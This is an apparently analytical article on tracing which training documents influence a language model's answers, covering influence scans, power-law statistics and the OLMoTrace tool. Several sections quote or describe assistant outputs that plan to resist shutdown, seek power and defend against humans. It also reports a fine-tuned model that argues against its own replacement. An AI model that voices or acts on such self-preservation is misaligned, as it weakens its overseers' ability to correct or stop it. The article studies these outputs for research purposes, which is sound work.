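In the paperclip query, the user asked for a good plan to make a large number of paperclips and suggested thinking "like a superintelligent goal-directed agent". The assistant proposed building a huge automated factory, defending it against attempts to shut it down, and continuing until resources ran out.

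The small model's top passage is the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. The rest of its top five are a guide to server monitoring, an article about search engines, a student's list of musical compositions and a thread of relationship advice.

The large model's top five are:

- an essay about a computer game in which the player turns the universe into paperclips;
- part of a philosophical argument that we may be living in a computer simulation;
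- an interview about abolishing suffering in a posthuman future;
- an article suggesting that an AI with a motive for self-preservation might hide its abilities until it was safe from human intervention;
- an explanation of why an AI with almost any goal, including making paperclips, would try to gain power.

Three of the five passages deal with machines pursuing their own goals. The other two are about simulation and posthumans, but the same circle of writers tends to discuss all these subjects. The model may therefore have associated the paperclip plan with a whole body of writing, not only with the thought experiment itself. Grosse says that the top 20 were mostly posts on LessWrong (a forum where people have long discussed AI risk) and similar texts, and that a large fraction explicitly mentioned the paperclip maximiser.

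The superintelligence query began with a more neutral question, "What are your goals?" The assistant replied that it wanted to become superintelligent, acquire resources, survive and thrive, and defend itself against humans and "other hostile agents". For the small model, the top passage is a jumble of text about hacking Minecraft servers, which mentions a game where players gather resources, survive and defend themselves against "other hostile players". For the large model, the top passage is an essay arguing that any machine with a purpose will want to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the purpose if it is dead. A robot sent to fetch coffee would therefore have a reason to disable its off switch.

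### The harmful trade

In the last of the four exchanges, the user tells the assistant that it has one module for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The helpfulness module proposes that it give one answer that is very helpful but slightly harmful, and in return the harmlessness module can make the next answer very harmless but slightly unhelpful. Both would be happier on average under this deal. The assistant calls this a terrible idea. It says such trades encourage "a race to the bottom" and set the modules against each other, and that explicit constraints on harm would be better.

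The small model's top passage is a comment on parody and misinformation that also contains the phrase "a race to the bottom". The large model's top passage uses a cleaning robot to introduce problems in AI safety. The robot might scratch the floor by trying a wire brush on a stain, or throw away an office plant because it has never seen one. The passage recommends limits on exploration and a reward signal that rules out catastrophic actions.

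Like the assistant, this passage favours constraining the worst outcomes over maximising an average. But it doesn't discuss bargains or conflicting duties, and the printed text doesn't contain the assistant's argument, so the model didn't copy the argument from this passage. The model seems to have drawn on engineering advice for what reads like a moral judgment, though we can't tell from a single printed passage whether moral philosophy or ordinary ethical advice ranked nearly as high.

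### Abstraction increases with scale, while scores fall

The study prints a score for at least one passage per model for three of these queries:

| Query | 810-million-parameter model | 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 0.910 ("paper" repeated) | 0.075 (self-preserving AI, ranked fourth) |
| Superintelligence | 0.229 (Minecraft servers) | 0.088 (coffee robot) |
| Harmful trade | 0.681 (parody and misinformation) | 0.126 (cleaning robot) |

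According to these estimates, one more copy of the repeated word "paper" would make the paperclip plan about 2.5 times as likely in the small model. One more copy of the article about self-preservation would make the plan only about 8 percent more likely in the large model. A high score therefore doesn't show that a passage explains the output well, and scores can't be used to compare relevance across models of different sizes. Even in the large model, each of these passages has a small effect, and the influence is spread over very many others.

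The same change with scale appears in queries unrelated to values. When a user tricked the assistant into describing Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada, the small model's top 50 passages all contained keywords from the reply, such as "Nickelback". The large model's top 50 included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. Anthropic calls this growing abstraction perhaps the study's most striking trend. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this trend, the results for the largest model studied may not hold for the bigger one behind the assistant.

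### Korean and Turkish versions of the refusal

Translation gives a cleaner test of whether shared wording explains the influence. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish. For each model, they took the ten English passages that most influenced the English query and measured their influence on the translations.

In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the Korean and Turkish refusals. Their influence grew with model size, and Grosse says that in the 52-billion-parameter model it was just as strong across languages as within English. A factual query about the composition of water showed a similar trend.

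The cross-language result is the best evidence in the study against copying. An English passage and a Korean reply have almost no tokens in common, so the influence has to run through something the two languages share inside the model. The researchers had also picked the passages because they scored highest in English, which should have made the scores in other languages look lower. But the study shows the results only as shades of colour for ten passages and doesn't discuss them individually. It would be useful to know whether the polemic about jihadists kept its influence in Korean, because any influence that came from matching the word "continuation" should have disappeared.

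### Restricting the scores to some of the layers

Each score is a sum over the model's layers, so it can be broken down by layer. Averaged over the top 500 passages for each of 50 queries, influence in the largest model was spread almost evenly from the bottom layers to the top, but the distribution varied by type of query. Influence on famous quotations and simple facts was concentrated in the upper layers, and influence on arithmetic and programming was concentrated in the middle layers. Influence on the role-playing queries was also mostly in the middle layers, with some in the lower and upper layers.

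To see what kind of match each part of the stack picks up, the researchers took the 10,000 highest-scoring passages for the superintelligence query and ranked them again, using only a third of the layers at a time:

- **Upper layers:** the top passage was a management text about organisations that "survive and thrive" in a changing business environment.
- **Middle layers:** it was the essay about the coffee robot.
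- **Lower layers:** it was a piece of futurism that mentions fake "superintelligent video".

The most influential documents shared words with the answer in the upper and lower layers, but shared an idea with it in the middle layers. This suggests that readers aren't just projecting the theme of a machine protecting itself onto the list. It also shows that the common shortcut of computing influence only in the final layer can mislead. Here, it might have led someone to conclude that the assistant's stated wish for power came from business writing.

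The pattern was less consistent in the smallest model, where role-play was not concentrated in the middle layers for the superintelligence and trade queries.

### What the crowdworkers found

Judging whether a passage is related to a reply takes interpretation, and the researchers knew what they were looking for, so they also hired crowdworkers through the company Surge AI. For each of seven queries, the crowdworkers summarised six of the most influential passages and described how each related to the reply, without giving numerical ratings. Grosse and colleagues report that the crowdworkers found most of the passages relevant.

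This is weaker support than it sounds. The instructions told the workers that the passages may have influenced the chatbot and that "some connections might be subtle", which encouraged them to find connections. The study describes no comparison with random passages. The results for a physics question about a bullet fired without gravity or air resistance show how much depended on the reader. For the largest model, five of the six passages were about physics. The sixth was about photography, and a worker suggested that the link might be the word "shots". The smallest model's list included two passages about rowing machines. The worker saw a connection to one through the word "resistance" and, in the other case, the worker saw no connection.

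### Imitation or planning?

Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model role-plays by imitating examples in the training data and by learning explicit descriptions of how certain kinds of agents behave. They have fairly strong evidence against copying. They found no near-identical sentences, even in the search that favoured passages with shared words, and shared wording can't easily explain the Korean and Turkish results. Their evidence against planning is much weaker, because although they saw no passages about complex plans, they admit that the influence of such passages could be too spread out to show. They therefore rely on Occam's razor, arguing that imitation is enough to explain the replies without assuming anything more sophisticated.

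The study's arithmetic queries offer a rough comparison for judging how much the missing planning documents should count. For a word problem about selling clips, the large model's top two passages were a worked trigonometry exercise and a step-by-step calculation of how many friends people have on average. So the method can find passages that carry out a similar procedure when a reply requires one. If the model had planned its paperclip factory, we might expect business plans or military strategy near the top, but the five printed passages include neither.

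But planning is harder to recognise in a text than arithmetic. The man in the desert also reasons from a problem to a solution. His throat is too dry to call for help, so he looks for something to drink. Someone looking for a survival instinct will see one in this passage, though a reader with planning in mind could take it as an example of that instead.

The essay about the coffee robot poses a bigger problem because it spells out the reasoning that would lead a planner to resist shutdown, and we can't tell from its score whether the model learned that reasoning or only the conclusion. Grosse and colleagues count learning from such descriptions as support for their hypothesis, so their use of "imitation" covers both.

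Changing the prompt is a more direct test. Grosse says in his talk that asking the same question about staplers doesn't produce this sort of plan. A model that worked out its plan from the goal should have treated staplers like paperclips, since a factory, raw materials and protection from interference are equally useful for making both. This is good evidence that the paperclip reply depends on a familiar story. But Grosse mentions the result only in passing and gives no figures, and the prompt openly invited the model to play a superintelligent agent. He reports no similar test for the shutdown reply, where the user didn't suggest a character.

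Imitation is therefore the better explanation of the paperclip plan and a plausible one for the refusal. The argument from simplicity depends on how capable the models were. Grosse and colleagues thought sophisticated planning was rather implausible in the models of the time, but this assumption would need retesting in models that can carry out long plans.

### How the method's limits affect these answers

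The scans covered only a small part of the pretraining data, so which passages they found depends partly on chance. The sample included the 512 tokens about HAL but may have missed other scenes from the same novel. The named passages are better treated as examples of the kinds of text that influenced the reply than as its sources.

The scores also leave out the attention layers. To answer in character, a model has to use attention to carry information about who is speaking from the prompt into the reply. The scores could therefore miss some of what a model learns about playing a role, though nobody has measured how much.

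The filter for spurious passages is another source of uncertainty. For each passage, the researchers took the influence of every token and divided the square root of the sum of squares by the sum of absolute values. The result is 1 if all the influence comes from one token, and they set aside passages above two thirds. A passage is removed if two tokens share the influence equally, which gives 0.71, but stays if three do, which gives 0.58. The filter would therefore also remove a passage that really affected the reply through a single word.

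Word order also affects influence scores, so a scan could miss relevant stories. The researchers invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and tested made-up training sentences against it. Rewording a sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last, but a sentence that put the name first had no more influence than the name alone. If the same holds for the shutdown query, a story in which a machine begs for its life before the threat of shutdown appears would score lower than one that puts the threat first. On this point, at least, training experiments support the scores. Grosse reports that Owain Evans and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts in one order and found that it did no better than chance when tested in the other.

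The most serious limit is that the scans cover only pretraining, and later training can strongly affect what an assistant says about itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tracks how likely OLMo 2 1B is to continue "As an AI language model, I don't have" with words about inner experience. The probability stayed near zero through four trillion tokens of pretraining, although the corpus contains the phrase. Fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues then multiplied it by about 200. An influence scan of the pretrained model would have missed the main source of this denial.

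Fine-tuning can also produce the opposite attitude. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on single-turn examples that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. The model then argued against being shut down or replaced because its accumulated context and unfinished work would be lost. In one test it played a university help desk during an account migration, and a judge scored its self-preserving advocacy 8 out of 10, though the model neither refused nor deceived anyone. Fine-tuning could also have contributed to the 2023 assistant's claim to "enjoy living and learning", even though that claim sounds closer to fiction than these practical arguments do.

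*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to character traits. In OLMo-3, these directions were present after 0.22 percent of pretraining, and post-training changed how strongly the traits appeared without erasing the directions. This supports looking for the origins of an assistant's character in the pretraining data, but it is a problem for influence scores, which can miss texts that taught a model something early. The study does not establish which data shaped the traits.

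### Later scans

Nobody appears to have published a later influence scan that ranks individual pretraining documents by their influence on a moral or self-preserving answer from an open-data model. This gap is surprising because open-data models would let other researchers check Anthropic's findings. The STRIDE rerun of the shutdown question doesn't fill the gap because it left out Qwen's original pretraining data.

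The closest work on a moral subject is *Small edits, large models*, in which Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 Wikipedia edits by a group of volunteers who add sourced information about the treatment of animals. They paired each of 36 edited sections with another section of the same article and ranked all 72 with TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B. The edited sections filled 68 percent of the top five places for questions about animal welfare and 52 percent for other questions about the same companies and people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

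This shows that the method can separate a value-related topic from the entity it concerns, but it gives little evidence of where Llama's views come from. The edits were compared with 36 other sections, not with the rest of the corpus. Many of the questions were also about facts, such as a supermarket's welfare policy. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that animal-welfare texts by other writers might have had the same effect.

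*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* covers far more text, but it ranks documents by feature activation instead of influence scores. The researchers measured how strongly each of a million web documents activated internal features that can make a model behave badly. The top documents often featured dark villains, manipulation and domination, and many came from blogs and fan pages about fictional characters. For some features linked to sarcasm, no single topic made up more than a tenth of the top documents. The documents about villains resemble the science fiction in the shutdown scan. But strong activation shows only that a model detects a theme in a document, not that it learned the theme from that document.

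Researchers have begun to use open-data models to study the later stages of training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 to post-training examples. In one test, OLMo 3 7B gave harmful answers to role-play requests 39.3 percent of the time after fine-tuning on example dialogues, and 70.0 percent after further training on pairs of better and worse replies.

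## How widely the influence on a single answer is spread

The passages ranked highest in an influence scan can share a theme even though each contributes very little. Anthropic puts the number of training examples that influence a typical response somewhere between a handful and millions. A small fraction of the training data accounts for most of the influence, but that fraction still contains many passages.

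### How large the largest scores are

For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues plotted the highest influence scores for eight queries, including the shutdown reply. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage scored above 1.

A score of 0.1 means that one more copy of the passage would multiply the answer's probability by e^0.1, an increase of about 10.5 percent. The shutdown reply is 58 words long, so if we assume about one nat of information per word, it carries about 60 nats. If the effects added, it would take 600 passages with a score of 0.1 to reach that total. Such passages are rare, so the real number would have to be much larger. At 0.01 each, it would take 6,000. Grosse and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that the model learned such answers from many examples together rather than from one or a handful.

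This argument is sound for the reply as a whole, but the 60 nats cover every word, including grammar and phrasing, and the decision to refuse may account for very little of that. If the model were equally likely to consent and to refuse, choosing to refuse would account for only 0.69 nats, and seven passages with a score of 0.1 could supply that if they affected only the choice. Thousands of documents could therefore influence the wording of a refusal even if the decision to refuse depends on far fewer. To separate the two, researchers could score the difference in log-probability between a refusal and a similarly worded consent. Grosse and colleagues scored whole completions, so their scores don't measure how widely the influence on the decision is spread.

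### A power law at the top of the ranking

To see how quickly influence scores fall off, Grosse and colleagues scanned more than 5 million unfiltered passages per query and fitted several standard curves to the 500 highest scores (the top 0.01 percent). A power law fitted best for most queries.

Under a power law, doubling the score always divides the number of passages that reach it by the same factor, whatever the starting score. Human height doesn't follow this pattern, since many people are 180 centimetres tall and nobody is twice that. A power law has a heavy tail, so a few passages can score many times higher than the rest, with no sharp line between the two groups. Grosse and colleagues found no query from ordinary use of the assistant for which a single passage dominated.

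A lower power-law exponent means a heavier tail. The reported exponent is 2.28 for the shutdown reply, 2.1 for one of the paperclip queries and 2.57 for a factual query about what water is made of.

They also tested whether a power law plausibly describes the scores. The test draws artificial samples from the fitted curve and counts how often they lie further from it than the real scores do. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend rejecting the power law unless this happens more than 10 percent of the time. The figure for the shutdown reply was 92 percent. The superintelligence query was right on the threshold. Two of the eight queries failed with 1 percent, including the water query, whose exponent therefore means little.

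Passing the test doesn't prove that the scores follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues also recommend comparing the power law with other heavy-tailed curves, including the log-normal, which Grosse and colleagues don't list among their alternatives. We can be fairly confident that the tail for the shutdown reply is heavy, but less confident about its exact shape.

### What an exponent of 2.28 means

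There is a further problem with the exponents, because the paper's formula and its commentary imply different conventions. According to the formula, the share of tail passages that score at least x is:

(x / x_min)^(−α)

Here x_min is the lowest score in the tail and α is the exponent. Grosse and colleagues also state that the *n*th moment of the distribution (the average of the scores' *n*th powers) is infinite whenever α is less than *n* + 1, and they conclude that the standard deviation is infinite for the shutdown query. With the formula as printed, however, the *n*th moment is infinite only when α is at most *n*. The shutdown query's α is 2.28, so its second moment, and therefore its standard deviation, would be finite.

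The remark about moments is correct if α describes the density (how common passages are at a given score) rather than the share of passages with at least that score. That share then falls with an exponent of α − 1, or 1.28 for the shutdown reply. Clauset and colleagues define α by the density. *Fitting heavy tailed distributions* (2014), a paper on software for such fits, gives the same rule for when the second moment becomes infinite.

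This difference of one changes the answer to how concentrated the influence is. If the share of passages above a score falls with exponent *a*, the top fraction *p* of the tail holds this share of the tail's total influence:

p^(1 − 1/a)

For the top 1 percent of the tail, *p* is 0.01. With *a* = 2.28, the exponent in this expression is 0.561 and the share is about 7.5 percent. With *a* = 1.28, the exponent is 0.219 and the share is about 37 percent. The table gives the same calculation for all three reported values of *a*.

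| Query | Reported exponent | Top 1 percent's share, using the formula | Top 1 percent's share, using the remark on moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 2.1 | 9% | 66% |
| Shutdown | 2.28 | 7.5% | 37% |
| Water | 2.57 | 6% | 19% |

The right-hand column fits the remark and is probably what Grosse and colleagues meant, since they also took their goodness-of-fit threshold from Clauset and colleagues. The formula most likely lacks a "+ 1" in the exponent. Chance variation can't explain the gap, because with 500 passages the standard error of the exponent is only about 0.06 under the density convention.

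These shares are for an ideal power law with no upper limit. In a sample of 500 passages, the top 1 percent is five passages, and the sample will usually lack the extremely high scores that contribute heavily to the ideal total. With an exponent of 1.28, the top five passages would typically hold about a fifth of the tail's influence, compared with 37 percent for the ideal power law.

The convention also affects the estimate of what the scan may have missed. Suppose the corpus contains a hundred times as many passages as the scan, and the best passage in the scan scores 0.1. If the power law holds throughout, the best passage in the whole corpus would typically score about 0.75 with an exponent of 2.28, and about 3.7 with an exponent of 1.28. One more copy of that passage would make the answer about twice as likely in the first case and nearly 40 times as likely in the second. A passage like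 that would be a concentrated source. The power law probably doesn't extend that far, but a scan of part of the corpus can't rule it out.

### The share held by the top 1 percent

Grosse and colleagues also measured concentration without fitting a curve. For each query to the 22-billion-parameter model, they calculated how much of the total positive score came from the highest-ranked passages. The top 1 percent accounted for between 12 and 52 percent, depending on the query.

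This 1 percent is a share of all the passages scanned, while the percentages in the table cover only the 500 passages in the tail. In a scan of 5 million passages, the top 1 percent is 50,000 passages. Even for the most concentrated query, about half of the positive influence came from those 50,000 passages, an average of 0.001 percent each. Grosse and colleagues call this distribution "highly sparse", which is true compared with an even spread. But 50,000 passages are still too many for anyone to read through, and deleting the top ten would probably change very little.

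Grosse and colleagues describe the share as a very crude measure, mainly because it leaves out negative scores. Suppose a hundred passages matter to an answer and score 0.01 nats each, for a total of 1 nat. A million others have no systematic effect, but each randomly scores plus or minus 0.00001. These nearly cancel out, leaving a net effect of about 0.01 nats, positive or negative. But counting only the positive scores adds 5 nats from half a million passages. The hundred passages that matter then seem to hold only a sixth of the influence, although they account for nearly all of the net effect. The researchers suspect that for this reason their figures understate how concentrated the influence is, and they know of no good way to correct them.

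Counting by passage can also make influence look more widely spread than it is. A novel of 100,000 words fills roughly 250 passages of 512 tokens, each with its own score, and a story copied across a thousand websites counts as a thousand sources. Someone who wants to know whether an answer depends on a few texts would first have to group duplicates and join the pieces of longer works.

Errors in attribution scores can also distort how widely influence appears to be spread. *STRIDE* reports a test of how well these scores predict what a model does when it has trained on only some of the documents, using 256 subsets of the pretraining data and models with between 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters. For TracIn, which compares gradients without correcting for curvature, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.15. With scores this noisy, the shape of the distribution may reflect the noise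 more than the model. Random errors of similar size would make the influence look diffuse, while a few very large errors would make it look concentrated.

EK-FAC seems to do better, though the evidence comes from small-scale fine-tuning. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, removed the 300 highest-scoring examples, and trained it again. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rose to 23.05 when they removed EK-FAC's choices, compared with 22.45 for TracIn's and 22.15 for random ones. EK-FAC clearly found examples that mattered, but a measure of spread depends on the sizes of the scores, and this test doesn't show that those are right.

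### Famous quotations as a control

An influence scan might also find no dominant source because it can't detect copying. Grosse and colleagues checked this with six famous passages and quotations that the assistant could complete from memory, including the Gettysburg Address and the first line of *Anna Karenina*. They searched the unfiltered data, so the keyword filter couldn't have helped. In every case, the top-ranked passages contained the exact text.

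This is a good control for blatant copying. If the shutdown reply had been a familiar speech that appears all over the web, the scan would very probably have found it. But famous quotations are the easiest case, because a text with thousands of copies will turn up in almost any large sample. The scan covers only part of the corpus, so it could easily miss a speech that appears only three times. The control also provides little evidence about whether a model copies an argument in new words, and Grosse and colleagues accept that there may be subtler memorisation they could not detect. Researchers could usefully repeat the control with passages they have planted in the corpus a known number of times, some of them reworded.

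The quotations also show that a model can copy a text even when the influence on its answer is diffuse. Judged by its largest score, the *Anna Karenina* line looks more diffuse than the assistant's plan to make paperclips, and we know the model copied it only because someone read the passages. Low scores spread over many documents therefore rule out dependence on any one document, but the answer could still depend on a single text that appears in many of them.

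### How facts differ from reasoning

The scores for one answer are easier to interpret when compared with scores for answers of a known kind. In 2024, Ruis and colleagues made the most systematic such comparison, using factual questions and questions that require calculation. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each, they computed EK-FAC scores for 5 million passages, or about 2.5 billion tokens, sampled from the pretraining data with roughly the same mix of sources.

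Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations, all simple by today's standards. Ruis and colleagues chose reasoning tasks that the model got right at least 80 percent of the time, so that it had plausibly learned a reliable method. They chose the factual questions so that half the answers were right and half were wrong.

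The two kinds of question differed in three ways:

- **Overlap between questions.** Passages that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence the others too. For two slope questions with different numbers, the correlation across all 5 million scores was 0.89. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation.
- **Influence per nat.** Relative to the completion's information content, individual passages usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts, and the amount varied less from question to question, especially in the larger model.
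- **Presence of the answer.** The researchers searched the top 500 passages for each question. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they found the answer for 55 percent of factual questions and 7.4 percent of reasoning questions. In the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero.

Some of the missing answers to the reasoning questions were in the data but ranked low. In a random part of the sample, the researchers found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in passages that ranked below the top 500. Material on how to do the calculation did rank highly. Code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

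Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving the answers. The overlap between questions is the most persuasive evidence for this, but some of it comes from layout. Two slope questions that shared the answer −22 had a correlation of only 0.55, apparently because one completion had fewer line breaks. To check how much layout mattered, the researchers wrote control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, such as how many children are on a bus that has 21 children on it. Most pairs of control questions showed no correlation, and the highest correlation was 0.38, so layout probably doesn't explain most of the overlap.

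Because the scan was partial, the models could instead rely on a few rare documents for reasoning, which the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the top passages were clearly relevant, the overlap was strong, and the control questions behaved differently. It would also be odd for a model to depend on rare documents for subtraction and multiplication with small numbers, since the web is full of examples.

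Ruis and colleagues also found that documents' influence scores for the same question differed greatly between their two models. Across 36 questions put to both models, the average correlation between the two models' scores was just 0.02. Even for the capital of Belgium, where both models gave exactly the same answer, the correlation was only 0.19. The larger model may have learned from very different documents, as Ruis and colleagues suggest, or the scores may be very noisy. Either way, a ranking should not be treated as a fixed property of an answer, and a list of influential documents for one model's refusal may be a poor guide to which documents influenced another's.

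### Why the steepness of the ranking is a poor guide

Ruis and colleagues found that influence scores fell slightly more steeply with rank for reasoning questions than for factual ones. They plotted score against rank for the top 500 passages, with both on logarithmic scales, and measured the slope. Among questions that the larger model got right, the average slope was −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts. If retrieving a fact depended on fewer documents than using a general method does, the slope should be steeper for facts.

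They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. Chang and colleagues also found that many passages with a strong influence on a factual answer never state the fact. Some reinforce what the model expects from that type of relation, or make certain names and common entities more likely, so even a one-word answer can be influenced by many documents.

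But the difference in slope may be noise. The steepest ranking, with a slope of −0.45, was for a question about the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92), and its top passage was a table of times for a lunar eclipse in Kiribati in 1946. One mistaken score at the top can make a ranking look concentrated. Ruis and colleagues point out, however, that noise should affect both kinds of question equally, so it doesn't easily explain why they differed.

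These slopes also help check the exponents from Anthropic's study. A slope of −0.36 corresponds to an exponent of about 2.8 in the formula as Grosse and colleagues printed it. The shutdown exponent of 2.28 would give a slope of −0.44 under the formula, close to Cohere's steepest rankings, and −0.78 under the remark on moments, far steeper than any of them. This slightly favours the formula, but the two sets of rankings seem to differ anyway. In Cohere's models, the top 5 percent of positively ranked passages held about 20 percent of the positive influence, whereas in Anthropic's the top 1 percent held up to 52 percent. The remark therefore remains the better guide to what the exponents mean, though only the underlying scores could settle the question.

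### Which pattern value-laden answers resemble

Ruis and colleagues' study included no questions about values, and Grosse and colleagues did not divide their scores by information content. A rough comparison is still possible because Grosse and colleagues print the completions and some of the top scores. The table shows each score divided by the number of words in the completion, a crude substitute for its information content in nats. All the scores come from the 52-billion-parameter model.

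| Completion | Top score | Words | Score per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How economists measure inflation | 0.055 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Gettysburg Address | 0.452 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Rejecting the harmful trade | 0.126 | 96 | 0.13 |
| Wanting to become superintelligent | 0.088 | 73 | 0.12 |
| Word problem about selling clips | 0.083 | about 85 | 0.10 |
| First line of *Anna Karenina* | 0.009 | 9 | 0.10 |

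By this measure, the two value-laden answers score very close to the word problem and about a tenth as high as the fact about inflation. The *Anna Karenina* line shows how rough the measure is. The model knows that sentence so well that it carries few nats, and dividing by those would give a much higher figure. The long answers may also score low because a single passage usually bears on only part of them. The table is only suggestive because it uses one passage per query.

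The searches for matching text found no near-copies of the assistant's refusals, much as Cohere's scans almost never found the answers to reasoning questions. On both points we can compare, value-laden answers look more like reasoning than like factual recall.

Low influence scores and a lack of near-copies are consistent with the assistant reasoning its way to a refusal, but also with it imitating a genre. Ruis and colleagues compared retrieval with the use of a procedure, but a model that imitates a genre would also draw a little from each of very many documents and copy none of them.

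A small experiment on animal welfare suggests that the most influential documents can change between training runs while their subject stays the same. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 passages from edits about animal welfare and 118 unrelated passages from Wikipedia, with the documents in five different orders. They measured influence with MAGIC, a method that traces it back through every step of the fine-tuning. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents were all edits in every run, but the particular edits varied. One about a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from caged hens was in the top ten in four of the five runs, and several others were in three. The average edit had only about 0.003 more influence than the average unrelated passage, even though there were just 236 documents. Pretraining may not behave the same way, but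 the result is a reason to trust the subject of a top-ten list more than the specific documents in it.

For value-laden answers, a more informative test would be whether the influential documents overlap between questions, but neither study reports this. Researchers could collect an assistant's refusals in many different settings and check whether the same documents influence all of them. If every prompt involved an AI facing shutdown, however, stories about robots could produce the overlap without any reasoning by the model. A better set of prompts would vary the subject and keep the principle, for instance by asking about a broken promise between friends, between companies, and between a machine and its owner. If the same documents influenced all three answers, but had little influence on answers about the same characters when no promise was involved, that would be evidence that the model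 had learned something general about promises.

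## Matching the wording of moral answers against the training text

Influence scans usually score only a sample of the pretraining data, so they can miss a rare source. Searching for shared wording takes much less computation and can cover everything a model trained on, including its post-training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The tool highlights word sequences in an answer that also appear in the training data, and lists documents that contain them. It does not use the model's parameters, so it would return the same results if a person had typed the answer.

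### How OLMoTrace finds shared wording

The training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. To avoid reading all of it for every answer, OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array. A suffix is the text from a given position to the end. The text "a promise is a promise" has five suffixes, one starting at each word. In alphabetical order, they are:

- a promise
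- a promise is a promise
- is a promise
- promise
- promise is a promise

Sorting puts the two occurrences of "a promise" next to each other. A computer can then find any phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps even with trillions of suffixes.

The sorted list also makes it easy to find the longest match. Starting from a given token, OLMoTrace looks up the whole remainder of the answer. The remainder rarely appears in full, but the place where it would belong lies between two suffixes, and one of those shares the longest possible opening with it. OLMoTrace does this for every token in parallel, and then takes five steps:

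1. It drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Matches can't run past a full stop or a line break.
2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
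4. It merges overlapping matches into a single highlight.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a search-engine formula that, like TF-IDF, rewards rare words shared with the prompt and the answer.

Liu and colleagues timed the search on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens. It took 4.46 seconds per answer on a machine without graphics processors. They also had GPT-4o judge the results. It rated 63.3 percent of the top-ranked documents as on topic and the rest as off topic or too general, even though these also shared an exact phrase with the answer.

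Ai2's *Going beyond open data*, which introduced OLMoTrace in 2025, describes a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model that generated a false knowledge cutoff of August 2023, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the same wording in post-training examples, and Ai2 then removed such statements from the 32-billion-parameter model's post-training data. The match is convincing because the date was specific and wrong, so few other sources could explain it, but moral verdicts seldom contain such a distinctive detail.

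### Moral answers from OLMo-2-32B

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, put moral questions to 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and used OLMoTrace's method on the answers of one of them, OLMo-2-32B. The questions came from four collections:

- **MoralExceptQA** has 148 cases in which someone breaks a rule and may have a good excuse.
- **ETHICS** has more than 130,000 items on commonsense morality, duty, justice, well-being and virtue.
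- **CMoralEval** is a Chinese collection, from which the researchers took 6,072 items.
- **UNIMORAL** has dilemmas and judgments gathered separately from speakers of each language. The researchers used 194 per language.

The model had to reason step by step, give its verdict as a number (such as 1 for permissible), and add a short explanation. In a revised version of the study, the researchers traced 26,382 English answers from all four collections, 6,072 Chinese answers to CMoralEval, and 970 answers to UNIMORAL in its five non-English languages.

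The paper concludes that the model abstracts from its training data rather than reproducing it. The main evidence is that verbatim overlap between the model's answers and the training text was only about 3 percent. On UNIMORAL, it ranged from 1.8 percent in Hindi to 3.9 percent in Russian. The overlap was also the same for right and wrong verdicts. About 86 percent of the matched text was in the step-by-step reasoning, and only about 1 percent was in the verdict.

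The web page that English answers matched most often was a textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management, with 10,923 matches. An online debate about utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one with the best overall consequences, was second. A pastor's blog post comparing abortion to the Holocaust had 8,159 matches. Chinese answers matched an essay-writing service's article on executives' self-interest, but also an article about a restaurant's interior and commentary on the video-game industry.

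Some of these matches probably come from the wording of the prompts. For several parts of ETHICS, the prompt names or explains an ethical theory, and the model uses the same terms in its answer. Matches containing the vocabulary of moral theory were common in those parts and almost absent from the commonsense part, where the prompt names no theory. The textbook and the debate may therefore rank highly because the prompts mention theories, regardless of what led the model to its verdicts.

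### Which stage of training the matches came from

For English answers, Farid and colleagues found that 96.4 percent of the matched documents came from pretraining, 0.8 percent from mid-training (a shorter phase on selected text), and 2.8 percent from post-training. The table compares these figures with the size of each stage, calculated from counts in Liu and colleagues.

| Stage | Share of matches | Share of all documents | Share of all tokens |
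|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 96.4% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| Mid-training | 0.8% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Post-training | 2.8% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

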